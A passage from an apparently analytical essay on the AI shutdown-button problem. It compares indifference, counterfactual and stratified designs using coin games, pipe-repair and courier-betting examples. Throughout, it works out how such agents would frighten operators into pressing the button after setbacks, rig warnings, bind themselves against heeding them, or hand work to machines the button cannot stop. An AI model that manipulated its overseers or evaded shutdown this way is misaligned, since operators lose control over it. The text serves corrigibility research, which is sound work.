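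In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent sends a courier to one of the two countries with a bet on which will win. The courier argues eloquently for peace and will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10 per cent chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country. In the option names below, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

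| Option | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two conditions then require four preferences:

1. NS over NN, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Northland either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
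2. SS over NS, by weak indifference. SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins.
3. SN over SS, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Southland either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
4. NN over SN, by weak indifference. NN is better by 0.1 whoever wins.

The agent therefore prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN, so its preferences are circular. If it acted on them, it would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

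A commenter translated the example into the shutdown problem. Northland wins if there is no press. Sending the courier to Northland means acting in a way that looks dangerous, which makes a press likely, and sending him to Southland means looking safe. Betting on Northland means setting up projects that are useful only if the agent keeps running, while betting on Southland means doing cautious work that people can interrupt without loss.

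A no-press planner chooses NN, which it values at 1. It alarms its operators, which makes a press 90 per cent likely, but invests as if no press were coming, so its true expected utility is 0.1. A fixed-weight planner with equal weights values NN and SS at 0.5 each and gets 0.1 from either. An ordinary maximiser gets 0.8 by making one result likely and investing accordingly.

#### What the proof assumes

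The proof needs a situation in which the agent can change the probability of the event and bet on it. If no available action affected the event, the two conditions would never conflict, because an action that is better whether or not the event happens would also be better overall. Audere shows that one can construct a conflicting case for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another. The proof also assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycles and that both conditions hold in every situation. It doesn't assume that the agent can rank every pair of options, so incomplete preferences avoid the conflict only if they violate one of the conditions.

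The expected utilities in the first condition are calculated by conditioning, which leaves the event's usual causes in place. The condition therefore allows the agent to toss a coin to choose between NS and SN, as one reply to the post suggested. This mixture gives each country an even chance and has an expected utility of 0.8. Its expected utility is also 0.8 given either country's victory, although neither NS nor SN does well in both cases. This happens because a Northland victory is evidence that the agent chose SN, which bets on Northland. If something outside the graph determined the winner, the mixture's expected utility would be only 0.4.

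The mixture is attractive if all the options are available, but it doesn't break the circle among the original four. As the reply acknowledged, it also depends on NS and SN being tied. If one were slightly better, the agent would have to give up some utility to keep the war even.

#### Which condition each side gives up

An agent that ignores the causes of a press doesn't bet sensibly on whether one will come, even when the bet can't affect the press. Audere makes this point about the compensated agent that Soares and colleagues describe. Suppose the agent's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible a year from now, and it can place a sealed bet on whether a press will come. Nobody opens the bet for 364 days, so it can't affect the press. The agent will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if there is no press and destroys a million if there is one, no matter how likely a press is.

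Thornley's POST-agents, which have preferences only between lives of the same length, also violate the condition. In the bank account example, the agent makes an investment worth an average of 3 cents instead of taking a dollar, although neither choice affects when it is shut down.

Anyone who wants agents to heed warnings needs sane pure bets, or something close to it. Following the coin and always making paperclips leave the press equally likely, but following the coin earns 2.5 instead of 1.5. So unless its preferences are cyclic, an agent that heeds every such warning must violate weak indifference somewhere, meaning it will sometimes give up utility to make a press more or less likely.

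Limiting sane pure bets to choices that have no effect on the press would not remove the circle. Someone could offer the agent only NN and NS. The courier goes to Northland either way, so the choice doesn't affect who wins, and the condition still applies. The same is true of SS and SN.

But the proof doesn't support ignoring the coin. In the coin game, following the coin earns 3 in the worlds with a press and 2 in the worlds without one, while always making paperclips earns 3 and 0 respectively. An agent can follow the coin and satisfy both conditions, so indifference doesn't force it to lose anything. The conflict arises only when the agent's options also change the probability of a press.

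### Whether the conditions are worth keeping

According to one reply, sane pure bets should be dropped because the condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on why. In the reply's example, an AI is developing a way to raise human intelligence. It could run careful trials and win people's approval, or it could alter people so that they never want to press the button. If both plans make a press almost impossible and the second produces results sooner, sane pure bets favours the second. The reply's proposed alternative is for the agent to use causal counterfactuals, with fixed weights on the two goals.

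This is a good objection to the condition as Audere states it, but it doesn't apply to the coin game, where the agent can't affect the button press or the people who make it. The proposed replacement is the fixed-weight planner, which overvalues Taylor's ticket.

Another commenter proposed an agent that cares only about what happens when a switch is on. It would send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland and see no reason to change. Audere answered that such an agent would accept arbitrarily poor odds in a bet that the switch will be on. The commenter replied that an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't make plans to secure good outcomes for itself after a press. Audere granted that the two conditions are not a final account of corrigibility, but pointed out that this AI would risk a million dollars to win one cent on a bet that the button won't be pressed. The commenter's point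 is reasonable if the agent's plans after a press would serve only itself. It is less convincing for the pipe-repair agent, whose preparations protect other people from a leak.

One could also question indifference itself, because a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. Weak indifference can account for this evidence because it uses the utility of outcomes, but it doesn't let the agent act to change how often people find reason to stop it. Someone who treats a press as evidence of a problem may see nothing wrong with an agent that works harder to avoid giving people reason to press the button.

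### Where each failure comes from

Designers can make an agent ignore the causes of a press in at least three ways, and each leads to a different mistaken bet.

| What the agent assumes when it plans | It overvalues a ticket that pays if | Reason to prevent resistance after a failed press? | Reason to manage the news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's agent: something outside the graph sets the button | People intend a press and none happens | Yes | No |
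| Compensated agent: only worlds without a press count | No press happens | Hardly any | Yes |
| Hudson's agent: a press doesn't change the goal | A press happens and the agent carries on | Yes | No |

Hudson's agent would not buy Taylor's ticket, because it expects an intended press to happen. But it would buy a ticket that pays 1 if people press the button and the agent keeps working anyway. If the probability of a press is 0.5, the agent values that ticket at 0.5, although the ticket will pay nothing because the agent will stop when asked. Moving the cut in the causal graph changes which bets the agent gets wrong, but the agent still gets some wrong.

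The size of the mistake also depends on the weights. A fixed-weight planner with q = 1/2 would risk losing at most 1 if the button is pressed to gain 1 if it isn't. With q = 0.999, it would risk up to 999. The compensated agent would risk any amount, because it gives a press no weight.

Taylor's second problem comes from imagining a button that fails, so it also affects Hudson's agent if that agent's prediction includes what people do when they see it carry on after a press. The compensated agent mostly avoids this problem because, in worlds where no press occurs and the usual causes are intact, people have rarely tried to stop it, so it has little resistance to plan for.

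The compensated agent, however, can manage the news, meaning that it can raise its score without getting more resources. Suppose it will receive a whole number of units of resources from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and can commit beforehand to a rule for pressing its button. If it presses the button whenever it receives fewer than 10 units, it has 10 units in every world without a press. The plan therefore scores 10, although the agent still receives 5.5 units on average. Under a causal counterfactual, the same plan scores 5.5, so the agent gains nothing from the rule. The comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* give this as a reason for keeping the counterfactual even though it leads the agent to make bad bets, because an agent that plans as if nothing could cause a press has no use for a device that causes one when things go badly.

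Accidental presses have a separate cause, the agent's indifference to whether a press occurs. Even if the cauldron-filling machine in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* learned to pay attention to the operator's hand, it would remain indifferent and could still step on a button left on the floor.

Of these problems, only the failure to prepare comes from ignoring precursors in itself. The agent leaves the pipe uncapped, improves a production line it is about to stop using, or makes paperclips after the coin has landed tails. This happens under all three ways of planning, because an agent can't ignore a warning and also use it to prepare. How serious this is depends on how much damage an unprepared shutdown would do and whether routine precautions could prevent that damage.

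## Why heeding warnings tends to bring influence back

A fixed-weight planner ignores the coin because do(press) erases the arrow from the coin to the button. The obvious repair is to keep that arrow and condition on the press instead. With equal weights, the agent would then maximise

½ × E[Ua | no press; policy] + ½ × E[Ub | press; policy]

In the original coin game, this makes the agent follow the coin. The agent also has no reason to bias the coin, because the two kinds of world keep equal weights no matter how common each becomes. It seems to be the agent that heeds warnings, which nobody had a formula for. The flaw appears only when luck can vary among the worlds where the button isn't pressed.

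### Hiding setbacks behind a press

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips, unless a setback leaves it with none, which happens half the time. If button presses are independent of setbacks, half of the worlds without a press contain a setback, so the expected output in those worlds is 5. Now suppose the agent can frighten people into pressing the button exactly when a setback occurs. Then no world without a press contains a setback, so the expected output in those worlds is 10.

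| How the agent judges its output | It leaves people alone | It frightens people after every setback |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on no press | 5 | 10 |
| do(no press) | 5 | 5 |

Frightening people doesn't prevent setbacks. But if shutting down is worth the same after a setback as at any other time, the second half of the formula doesn't change, so the total rises.

The agent would sacrifice actual output to raise the no-press term. If scaring people reduced each successful batch from 10 paperclips to 6, the term would still rise from 5 to 6. But if people would otherwise have pressed the button only rarely, actual output would fall from nearly 5 to 3. The manipulation could also be hard to notice. If people already pressed the button half the time for unrelated reasons, they would press it just as often afterwards, but at moments the agent had chosen.

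The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1981 of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Critics use the phrase against evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Soares and colleagues applied the phrase to the compensated agent, whose score consists only of the no-press term. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its score rises from 5 to 10.

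The incentive also works in reverse. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the agent scores 0 until it removes the arm. People can have the same effect as the arm. If operators would shut the agent down after what it regards as a stroke of luck, it has a reason to change them so that they wouldn't. And an agent that can't reach its own button can commit itself to destructive action after every disappointment, so that people press the button.

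Long odds don't discourage such an agent. If it bought a lottery ticket and built a device to press its shutdown button unless the ticket won, it would value the plan as if winning were certain, even though the device would almost certainly press the button.

### How the 2025 account describes the failure

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this failure. In it, an imagined computer scientist suggests scaling the two utility functions so that the AI expects the same utility from each. This works only for a moment, because after a setback the AI expects less utility from running normally and so prefers that the button be pressed.

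The scientist then offers another idea, which the supplement leaves blank. The reply is that the idea amounts to an AI believing that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has a reason to terrify its user whenever it suffers a setback, so that setbacks coincide with presses. Because it treats presses as impossible, it then concludes that setbacks are impossible too. A footnote limits the claim to some of the proposals the writers had seen.

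The two agents want the button pressed for different reasons. After a setback, the agent with scaled utilities wants to be shut down because shutdown now gives it more utility. The agent that treats presses as impossible gets no extra utility from shutdown itself and uses the press to remove the setback from its calculation.

Comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints this passage, brought up designs that seem to escape the failure. One pointed to John Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which uses do(press) and do(no press) instead of conditional probabilities. Another said that a form of Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known adjustment to prevent managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals. Bob receives this kind of compensation on his walk across London. Both designs remove the incentive to manage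 the news, but Wentworth's subagents would ignore the coin, and Bob ignores Alice's thumb.

### Why the same cut makes the agent ignore the coin

An objection to Wentworth's design shows how much the choice between conditioning and a counterfactual matters. The objection involves three equally likely situations. In the first, people press the button, and in the second, they don't. The outcome in each is worth 0 under both goals, Ua and Ub. In the third, the agent wins a lottery that gives it control of the button, and the outcome is worth 6 under Ua and −6 under Ub whether or not the agent then presses it.

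| What the agent does if it wins control | Average Ua in worlds without a press | Average Ub in worlds with a press |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 |

With conditioning, leaving the button unpressed serves both goals. Normal utility rises because the worlds without a press now include the lucky outcome, and shutdown utility rises because the worlds with a press no longer include an outcome that is terrible by its standard. Two subagents with opposite goals would therefore agree to control the button.

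Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditioning, whereas his design sets the button from outside. Whatever the agent does with the button, the average of Ua over all three situations is 2 under do(no press), and the average of Ub is −2 under do(press). So neither subagent gains anything by controlling the button. The objector accepted this answer.

The counterfactual removes the agent's incentive to manage the news by erasing every arrow into the button. In the setback example, one of those arrows runs from the setback, through people's reactions, to the button being pressed. In the coin game, one runs from the coin to the button. Erasing every arrow therefore also makes the agent ignore the coin.

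If designers erase only the arrow from the agent's own action to the button, the agent that frightens people can still influence the button. It changes how people respond to a setback, so its influence reaches the button along the arrow that starts at the setback. An agent that heeds warnings needs that arrow, because it makes a setback a warning that the button may be pressed.

### Recalculating the chance of a press

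Another fix keeps the counterfactuals but updates their weights after each observation. In the coin game, the agent then makes the right item each time, a paperclip worth 3 after heads or a staple worth 2 after tails.

But before the toss, both weights are one half. The agent then scores always making paperclips at 1.5 and following the coin at 1.25, as it would under the channel-ignoring objective. It can foresee that it will follow the coin after seeing it, which is a mistake by its present standard. It would therefore give up as much as 0.25 in utility for a lock that lets its machinery make only paperclips. If it gave up 0.2 for the lock, its true expected utility would fall from 2.5 to 1.3.

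An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its present standard, it does not want to replace the way it will decide later. The agent that updates its weights is not reflectively consistent. This calculation is a reconstruction, because the comments under *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* mention a version with this fault but don't give its formula.

The inconsistency comes from using two different probabilities for the same combination of coin and button:

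- **Before the toss**, the agent multiplies the chance of each coin result by the chance of each button state, as if they were independent. Heads with a press gets a probability of one quarter, as does tails with a press.
- **After the toss**, it uses the chance of a press given the coin. Averaged over both results, this gives heads with a press a probability of one half and tails with a press a probability of zero.

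Following the coin therefore scores 1.25 beforehand, but the later scores of 3 and 2 average 2.5. An agent with ordinary probabilities never has this problem, because the value it gives a plan in advance is the average of the values it expects to give that plan after each possible observation.

In this game, the agent would give up at most a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs to bind itself. If both items were worth the same, it would have no reason to bind itself. The problem remains when the warning is less reliable. Replacing the coin with a hand that moves half the time and predicts a press correctly 90 per cent of the time would leave the scores beforehand at 1.5 and 1.25.

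The agent would also give up as much as 0.25 to avoid seeing the coin. If it doesn't see the coin, its weights stay at one half and it makes a paperclip, which is what it prefers beforehand. So if designers gave the agent updated weights to make it use warnings, it would give something up to avoid them.

The pipe-repair agent faces the same conflict at the start of a shift. It gives a button press a weight of 0.1, so it scores fitting a cap on every job at 5.4 per job and fitting one only after a warning at 5.04, although heeding the warning actually yields 8.56. If the agent can easily bind itself, it will decide to cap every pipe and will then behave as the fixed-weight planner does.

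#### Preventing the agent from editing itself

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* calls for an account of an AI that is "dynamically consistent and reflectively stable". Such an AI would keep the code that switches its goals even if it had access to that code, and any AIs it built would respect the button too. An agent that updates its weights might keep the code that switches goals but delete the code that responds to warnings.

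Blocking access to the code wouldn't remove the incentive. Before the toss, the agent could throw away its staple wire, sign a contract to deliver only paperclips, or give the job to a machine that can't see the coin. Designers would find it hard to forbid all such arrangements, because many look like ordinary business decisions.

An agent that binds itself in this way doesn't necessarily interfere with the button. It may become a fixed-weight planner, and then its designers lose only the ability to heed warnings that they tried to give it. The danger is greater if the agent can control its later choices by controlling the warnings.

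### Rigging the coin

In the original game, the agent can't affect the toss. Now suppose it can give something up to fix the result beforehand. It will still update its weights when it sees the coin, so it will make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. With a button press weighted at one half before the toss, its options score as follows.

| What the agent does to the coin | What it will make | Score before the toss | Chance of a press |
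|---|---|---|---|
| Fix heads | Paperclip | 1.5 | 100% |
| Leave it alone | Paperclip or staple | 1.25 | 50% |
| Fix tails | Staple | 1 | 0% |

The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.25 of its score to ensure the coin lands heads, which makes a press certain. The press adds nothing to the score, because the counterfactuals keep their equal weights whatever the agent does to the coin. The agent fixes the coin because it wants to make a paperclip later and knows it will do so only if the coin lands heads, so an agent that ignored the coin would have no reason to fix it.

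On a strict reading, this agent isn't influencing the press, because its purpose is to control its own later choice. That makes little difference to its operators, who no longer decide when the button is pressed. If a staple were worth 3 and a paperclip 2, the agent would make the coin land tails instead, and nobody would ever press the button. If the press depended on an anxious operator instead of a coin, the agent would have a reason to keep the operator calm, even if the operator was right to worry.

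The agent would have no reason to rig the coin if using a lock took a small enough deduction from its score. Using the lock and rigging the coin to land heads both score 1.5 before deductions, so the agent chooses whichever has the smaller deduction. If it chooses the lock, it leaves the coin alone, but it also ignores how the coin lands.

Matching the initial weights to the agent's real policy, as the channel-ignoring objective does, makes things worse here. If the agent plans to fix heads, a press is certain and gets all the weight. Fixing heads then scores 3, and leaving the coin alone scores 1.5, because the agent would make a paperclip only half the time. The agent would accept a loss of up to 1.5 to carry out the plan. A plan to fix tails also gives the agent a reason to follow it, since fixing tails then scores 2 and leaving the coin alone scores 1.

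### How far the examples generalise

These calculations show that particular ways of combining the two goals fail, but they don't prove that an agent must influence the press if it heeds warnings. Thornley's theorems concern agents that prefer the button pressed or unpressed, and they don't address warnings. Audere's impossibility proof comes closer, but it doesn't rule out an indifferent agent that follows the original coin.

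Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disagreed about how much to infer from failures of this kind. One argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's failure to solve corrigibility doesn't justify strong confidence that the problem is hard, because the 2015 paper considers only expected-utility maximisers. Another said that justifying such confidence would take something like 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions and working out how to evade the resulting impossibility theorems.

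*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* argues that difficulties in simple models suggest difficulties in real systems, since real-world complications don't make the problem easier. It also says that workshops with mathematicians produced no really good idea, but that people have put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. The failures are good evidence against the formulas people have tried, but much weaker evidence about formulas nobody has written down.

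### Warnings the agent cannot affect

The agent in the rigged game could affect the coin. Designers could instead let an agent heed only precursors beyond its reach. They could fix in advance a table r that gives the chance of a press after each possible warning, then score policies by

Σ P(warning) × [r(no press | warning) × E[Ua | do(no press), warning] + r(press | warning) × E[Ub | do(press), warning]]

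where the sum runs over the possible warnings, and each expected value also depends on the policy.

In the original coin game, the table sets the probability of a press at 1 after heads and 0 after tails. Following the coin scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. The scores after the toss also average 2.5, so the agent has no reason to bind itself. It also has no reason to frighten people after a setback, because their reactions don't change the table.

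This works only if the agent can't influence the coin. If the agent can choose how the coin lands, heads scores 3 and a fair toss scores 2.5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to make a press certain. That is twice what the agent with updated weights would give up.

Designers would also have to decide when to test whether the agent can affect a warning. Once the operator's hand has moved, the agent can't change that. But it may have been able to prevent the movement a minute earlier, and if the agent knew then that it would respond to the hand, it had a reason to prevent the movement. A warning is therefore safe to heed only if the agent could not have affected it at any earlier point.

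An agent may be able to influence how people respond to a warning even when it can't influence the warning itself. It can't make lightning strike, but it can persuade its operators to press the button after a strike. This gains it nothing if the table of press probabilities is fixed. If the agent learns the table from what its operators do, it can gain by changing their habits. For example, if lightning has destroyed its work and shutdown is still worth something to it, it would prefer them to press. Designs that try to heed a warning without influencing the press therefore need a source for these probabilities other than the operators' behavior.

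An agent that heeds only the warnings it can't influence will also ignore many of the most useful ones. In the example that first motivated heeding precursors, people might press the button because of lightning or too many paperclips, and the agent controls only the paperclips. People often want to stop an agent because of something it has done, so many of the warnings depend on its behaviour.

The pipe-repair example illustrates the loss. Suppose that in 4 of the 10 jobs with a warning, the operator walks to the button because of a storm, and in the other 6 because of something the agent did. Either way, a press still follows 90 per cent of the time. Over 100 jobs, an agent that heeds only the storm warnings earns about 642 and causes about 6 leaks. A no-press planner earns 500 and causes 10 leaks, while an agent that heeds every warning earns 856 and causes 1 leak.

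The list of warnings the agent cannot influence can also go out of date. A staff rota might predict when operators will test the button, and the agent might be unable to change the rota when the designers draw up the list. If the agent later gains access to the scheduling software, it can edit the rota to change how likely a press is, and heeding the rota gives it a reason to do so.

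## Designs that try to heed a warning without influencing the press

Three groups of proposals change the link between a press and the agent's goal, so that the agent can respond to a press but has no reason to influence it. Stuart Armstrong looked for ways to keep the odds of each goal fixed whatever the agent does. The forum post *Stop button* makes the goal depend on whether people want to press the button. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, divide the agent into two parts that each have a veto.

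### Three ways to fix the odds

In Armstrong's example, the chance that people press the button is one half until the agent does something that raises it to three quarters. The agent should gain nothing from this change. Armstrong compared three methods, which he called the evidential, causal and translation counterfactuals.

The evidential counterfactual has the agent plan with the probability fixed at one half and judge each goal by the worlds where that goal actually applies. This is the conditioning formula that makes an agent follow the coin but also gives it a reason to manage the news. Armstrong added that the formula doesn't correspond to any true reward function.

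The operator's hand predicts a press correctly 90 per cent of the time. Before the agent looks at the hand, a plan to heed it scores 2.25, against 1.5 for always making paperclips. But if the agent looks and then plans again with the odds of a press still at one half, a paperclip scores 1.5 and a staple 1, whatever the hand did, so the agent always makes a paperclip. Before looking, it would therefore have given something up to stop itself from planning again.

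The causal counterfactual replaces the press with a rare outside event, like Taylor's hidden die, and gives the agent a constant reward in all other worlds. The agent has no reason to touch the button, but it ignores the coin and has the two problems Taylor described.

The translation counterfactual leaves the agent's beliefs alone and changes what a press does. After the agent has raised the chance of a press to three quarters, the possibilities are:

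| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| People press and the agent switches to its shutdown goal | 1/2 |
| People press and the agent keeps its normal goal | 1/4 |
| People don't press and the agent keeps its normal goal | 1/4 |

Each goal still applies half the time, so the agent hasn't changed the odds of its own goals, but it now disregards one press in three.

### An outside event that depends on the facts

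The causal counterfactual ignores the coin because the die sets the button at random. An example from Armstrong and O'Rourke suggests a way around this. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the people are adults, and appearance indicates age correctly two times in three. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or ask for identification. A human then checks a random 1 per cent of people and corrects any mistakes.

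The robot gains 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification or if the human finds a mistake. Giving wristbands only to people who look like adults earns about 0.50 per person, while giving them to everyone earns 0.99. So the robot gives everyone a wristband.

To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drinks reward depend only on people the human has checked. The robot earns 1 for each drink it sells to a checked adult and loses 1 for each drink it sells to a checked minor. It can't affect who gets checked or how old they are, so it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It still pays attention to people's appearance, because age affects both how a person looks and what the human's check finds.

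The same idea would work in the coin game. Suppose that, on very rare occasions, a tamper-proof mechanism reads the coin and sets the button to match, and the agent's utility depends only on those occasions. Pushing the button then achieves nothing, but following the coin earns 3 after heads and 2 after tails, so the agent heeds the coin and leaves the button alone.

This mechanism does the same job as a fixed table of press probabilities, and it fails in the same way if the agent can rig the coin. The agent would also bet at any odds that the mechanism had operated, because it cares only about worlds in which that happened.

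### Correcting for the agent's own effect

Armstrong developed a method related to the translation counterfactual and called it the best way he had found to make an agent indifferent. Let w be the agent's ordinary estimate of the chance that its shutdown goal will apply, and w′ the weight it gives that goal when planning. The two start out equal. After each action and observation, the new weight is

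w′(after) = w(after) + [w′(before) − E[w(after) | action]]

The part in square brackets corrects for any change the agent expected its action to make on average, but it doesn't remove what the agent learns. When the agent watches the coin land, w rises to 1 after heads and falls to 0 after tails. The average stays at one half, so there is nothing to correct, and the agent makes the right item each time. Following the coin is worth 2.5 both before the toss and on average after it, so the agent has no reason to bind itself.

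Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent can give up 0.5 to push the button down. That would raise w from 0 to 1, but the correction would be −1, so w′ would stay at 0. The agent would still want a staple, so it would refuse. In this test, it behaves as the heeding agent should.

Sometimes the correction would push a weight below 0 or above 1. In Armstrong's earlier example, raising the chance of a press from one half to three quarters gives a correction of −1/4, so the weight on shutdown would be 3/4 after a press and −1/4 without one. The method instead uses the closest permitted weights with the right average, which are 2/3 after a press and 0 without one. The weight of 2/3 corresponds to the translation counterfactual, where the agent obeys two presses in three. Armstrong also considered allowing negative weights, but an agent with a negative weight on its shutdown goal would work against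 that goal.

#### Presses the agent expected to provoke

The correction can stop the button from working. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a press at 10 per cent, then does something it knows will make people press the button. When they do, the correction keeps the weight on shutdown at 10 per cent, and the agent mostly carries on with its normal goal. A press it hadn't expected to provoke would count in full, so the agent disregards people's objections most when it foresaw them.

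For a shutdown button, Armstrong suggested measuring the agent's effect against a fixed policy, so that the correction applies only when the agent departs from that policy. He accepted that the agent could still end up with a goal people didn't want. But he expected the approach to discourage the agent from shifting the odds of a press, because it would usually do better when people shared its goal. He also argued that if the agent later manipulated people into sharing its goal, this would on average only undo its earlier manipulation.

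#### Replacing people's decision with a coin toss

Armstrong's correction deals with bias, meaning an action that changes the average probability of a press. An agent can also influence the button without changing that average. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal gave the example of an agent that builds a robot to toss a coin and press the button or not depending on the result.

This led Armstrong to correct his account of the older methods. He had thought that the agent could affect the result in the causal version only by biasing it. The commenter pointed out that the agent can't affect the quantum event, and that it can affect the button without biasing it. Armstrong agreed that the causal counterfactual can't be biased or influenced, while the evidential one can be both.

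The coin-tossing robot is also a problem for the new method. Suppose people decide at random whether to press, but only after the agent has made its item. The agent gives each goal a weight of one half, makes a paperclip and scores 1.5. If it first builds a robot that tosses a coin and sets the button to match the result, it knows which item to make and scores 2.5. The chance of a press is still one half, so the method makes no correction. The agent would give up as much as 1 point to take the decision away from people.

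Side bets give the agent another reason to influence the press. Armstrong says the agent's bets will be accurate because it never acts as if something unlikely were true. But suppose it holds a ticket that pays 1 if the button is pressed, and money is worth the same under both goals. After tails, it would give up 0.5 to press the button and collect. The correction keeps its goal fixed but doesn't affect the value of the ticket. Audere's proof gives us reason to expect this, because an agent that bets sensibly on a press can't also be indifferent to it in every situation.

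### Judging by what people would have done

Armstrong thought a version of the method that corrected for influence in general would judge the agent by what people would have done if the agent had behaved differently. He first called this approach stratification. The example of a lottery shows why he wanted it.

People press the button half the time, and the agent has a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can achieve a utility of 1 on whichever goal applies, once it knows whether people have pressed. Without a win, the shutdown goal is worth 0 and the normal goal 0.5. If the agent leaves people alone, its expected utility is 0.1 when they press and 0.55 when they don't, an average of 0.325.

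Suppose the agent can arrange for people to press only if it wins. The shutdown goal is worth 1 in every world with a press, and the normal goal is worth 0.5 in every world without one. With the probability of a press fixed at one half, the arrangement scores 0.75, although winning is no more likely than before.

Armstrong objected to how the agent reached these final figures, which was by moving cases between the goals. Wins that would have come without a press now come with one, and losses move the other way. If the agent had instead raised the shutdown goal to 1 in every case, and some unrelated process had made presses rare, the agent would have deserved the credit.

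Stratified indifference assigns each case to the goal that would have applied if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. A plan a is then worth

P(press | default) × E[Ub | a, people would have pressed] + P(no press | default) × E[Ua | a, people would not have pressed]

Manipulating people leaves the agent worse off because of the cases in which it wins but people would not otherwise have pressed the shutdown button. In those cases people now press it, so the agent uses the win to raise the shutdown goal instead of the normal goal. The normal goal stays at 0.5, and the total score is 0.3.

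| Method | Score if it leaves people alone | Score if people press only after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential counterfactual | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| Corrected weights | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| Stratified indifference | 0.325 | 0.30 |

The corrected weights remove most of the gain but not all. When the agent loses, they leave 56 per cent of the weight on the normal goal, the only one worth anything after a loss, compared with 50 per cent if people choose freely. Stratification removes the remaining gain.

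In the coin game, the coin determines what people would have done, so a stratified agent follows the coin and scores 2.5. The agent gains nothing by forcing a press after tails, because its normal goal would still count as the right one.

#### When an idle agent would have given no offence

A comment on stratified indifference illustrates the main objection. Suppose impatient people would shut down an AI that did nothing, and patient people would not. The AI then tries to find out which kind it is dealing with, and should shut down only for the impatient ones, so it has reason to ignore patient people who press the button because of something it did.

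If the pipe-repair agent stood idle, a storm would still lead the operator to press the button, but the agent's own mistakes would not. The agent would heed the storm, but if people pressed the button because of a mistake it had made, it would still consider its normal goal the right one after the press.

Armstrong acknowledged that the agent isn't reflectively stable. Its later self will follow the goal that people actually choose, but its present self cares about the goal they would have chosen under the default. It has no particular wish to keep the button, as long as it can control how its later self behaves. He suggested using compensation to make the agent stable. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this compensation isn't stable either, since the agent would expect to gain or lose nothing by deleting it. They propose subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal,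 which should give the agent a small reason to keep the compensation.

Their formal version, the policy counterfactual, makes the whole reward depend on what would have happened under the default policy. At the concert, the default is to ask everyone for identification. That would be a poor way to run the door, but it's a useful standard because only adults would get wristbands. The robot can't change what would have happened under the default, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method isn't useful when people need actual control over the agent, which is the purpose of a shutdown button.

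### Making the wish to press the signal

*Stop button* keeps the button's real causes and instead imagines changing what people want. Its objective is

E[shutdown after a press | do(someone wants to press)] + E[Ua | do(nobody wants to press)]

The first term rewards the agent if the button is pressed and the agent stops within a short time, such as a minute. The second rewards it for its normal work. In both terms, something outside the causal graph sets people's wishes, so the agent can't improve its score by frightening or reassuring them.

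The link between the wish and the button remains intact, so the agent has a reason to keep the button working. If people couldn't reach the button, the first term would fall. This also avoids Taylor's second problem, because nobody wants to stop the agent in the worlds that count towards normal work, and so it has no resistance to prevent.

In the coin game, the coin leads the operator to want a press, and this wish makes the operator's hand move and press the button. Setting the wish from outside removes the coin's effect on it. Suppose the shutdown goal again rewards paperclips and both goals have equal weight. If the agent sees only the coin, it always makes paperclips. If it can tell what the operator wants before it chooses, it makes the right item each time and scores 2.5.

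The agent therefore ignores the causes of the wish but heeds its effects, including the hand. The machine in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* also ignores the hand, because its designers make the cut at the button. Moving the cut back to the wish lets an agent use the last warnings before a press, but not earlier ones such as a lightning strike or a pile of unwanted paperclips.

#### Flaws the post admits

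The agent would also give up the difference between 1.5 and 2.5 to learn what the operator wants. *Stop button* accepts that such an agent would build an elaborate system to watch people for a wish to press the button. Someone might trip and die on the way to it, so the agent would press it for them once it was sure they wanted to. The author didn't think this was a terrible problem, but defenders of ignoring precursors want to avoid such close observation.

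The design also does nothing about machines the agent has already set to work. In one of the post's scenarios, people press the button and the agent stops, but its drones carry on, kill everyone and turn the world into paperclips. This outcome still scores high on both terms of the objective. If something other than a person might press the button by accident, the agent has a reason to delegate work to machines that the button doesn't control. The author suggested adding a penalty for the agent's impact after a press, but hadn't worked it out.

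Another difficulty is deciding whose wishes count. If anyone on Earth can stop the agent, it may work only while everyone agrees. If only people nearby count, the rule doesn't cover an empty building. The agent also has a reason to keep those people alive, since dead people can't want the button pressed, but that doesn't mean it will treat them well.

### Soares and the author of *Stop button*

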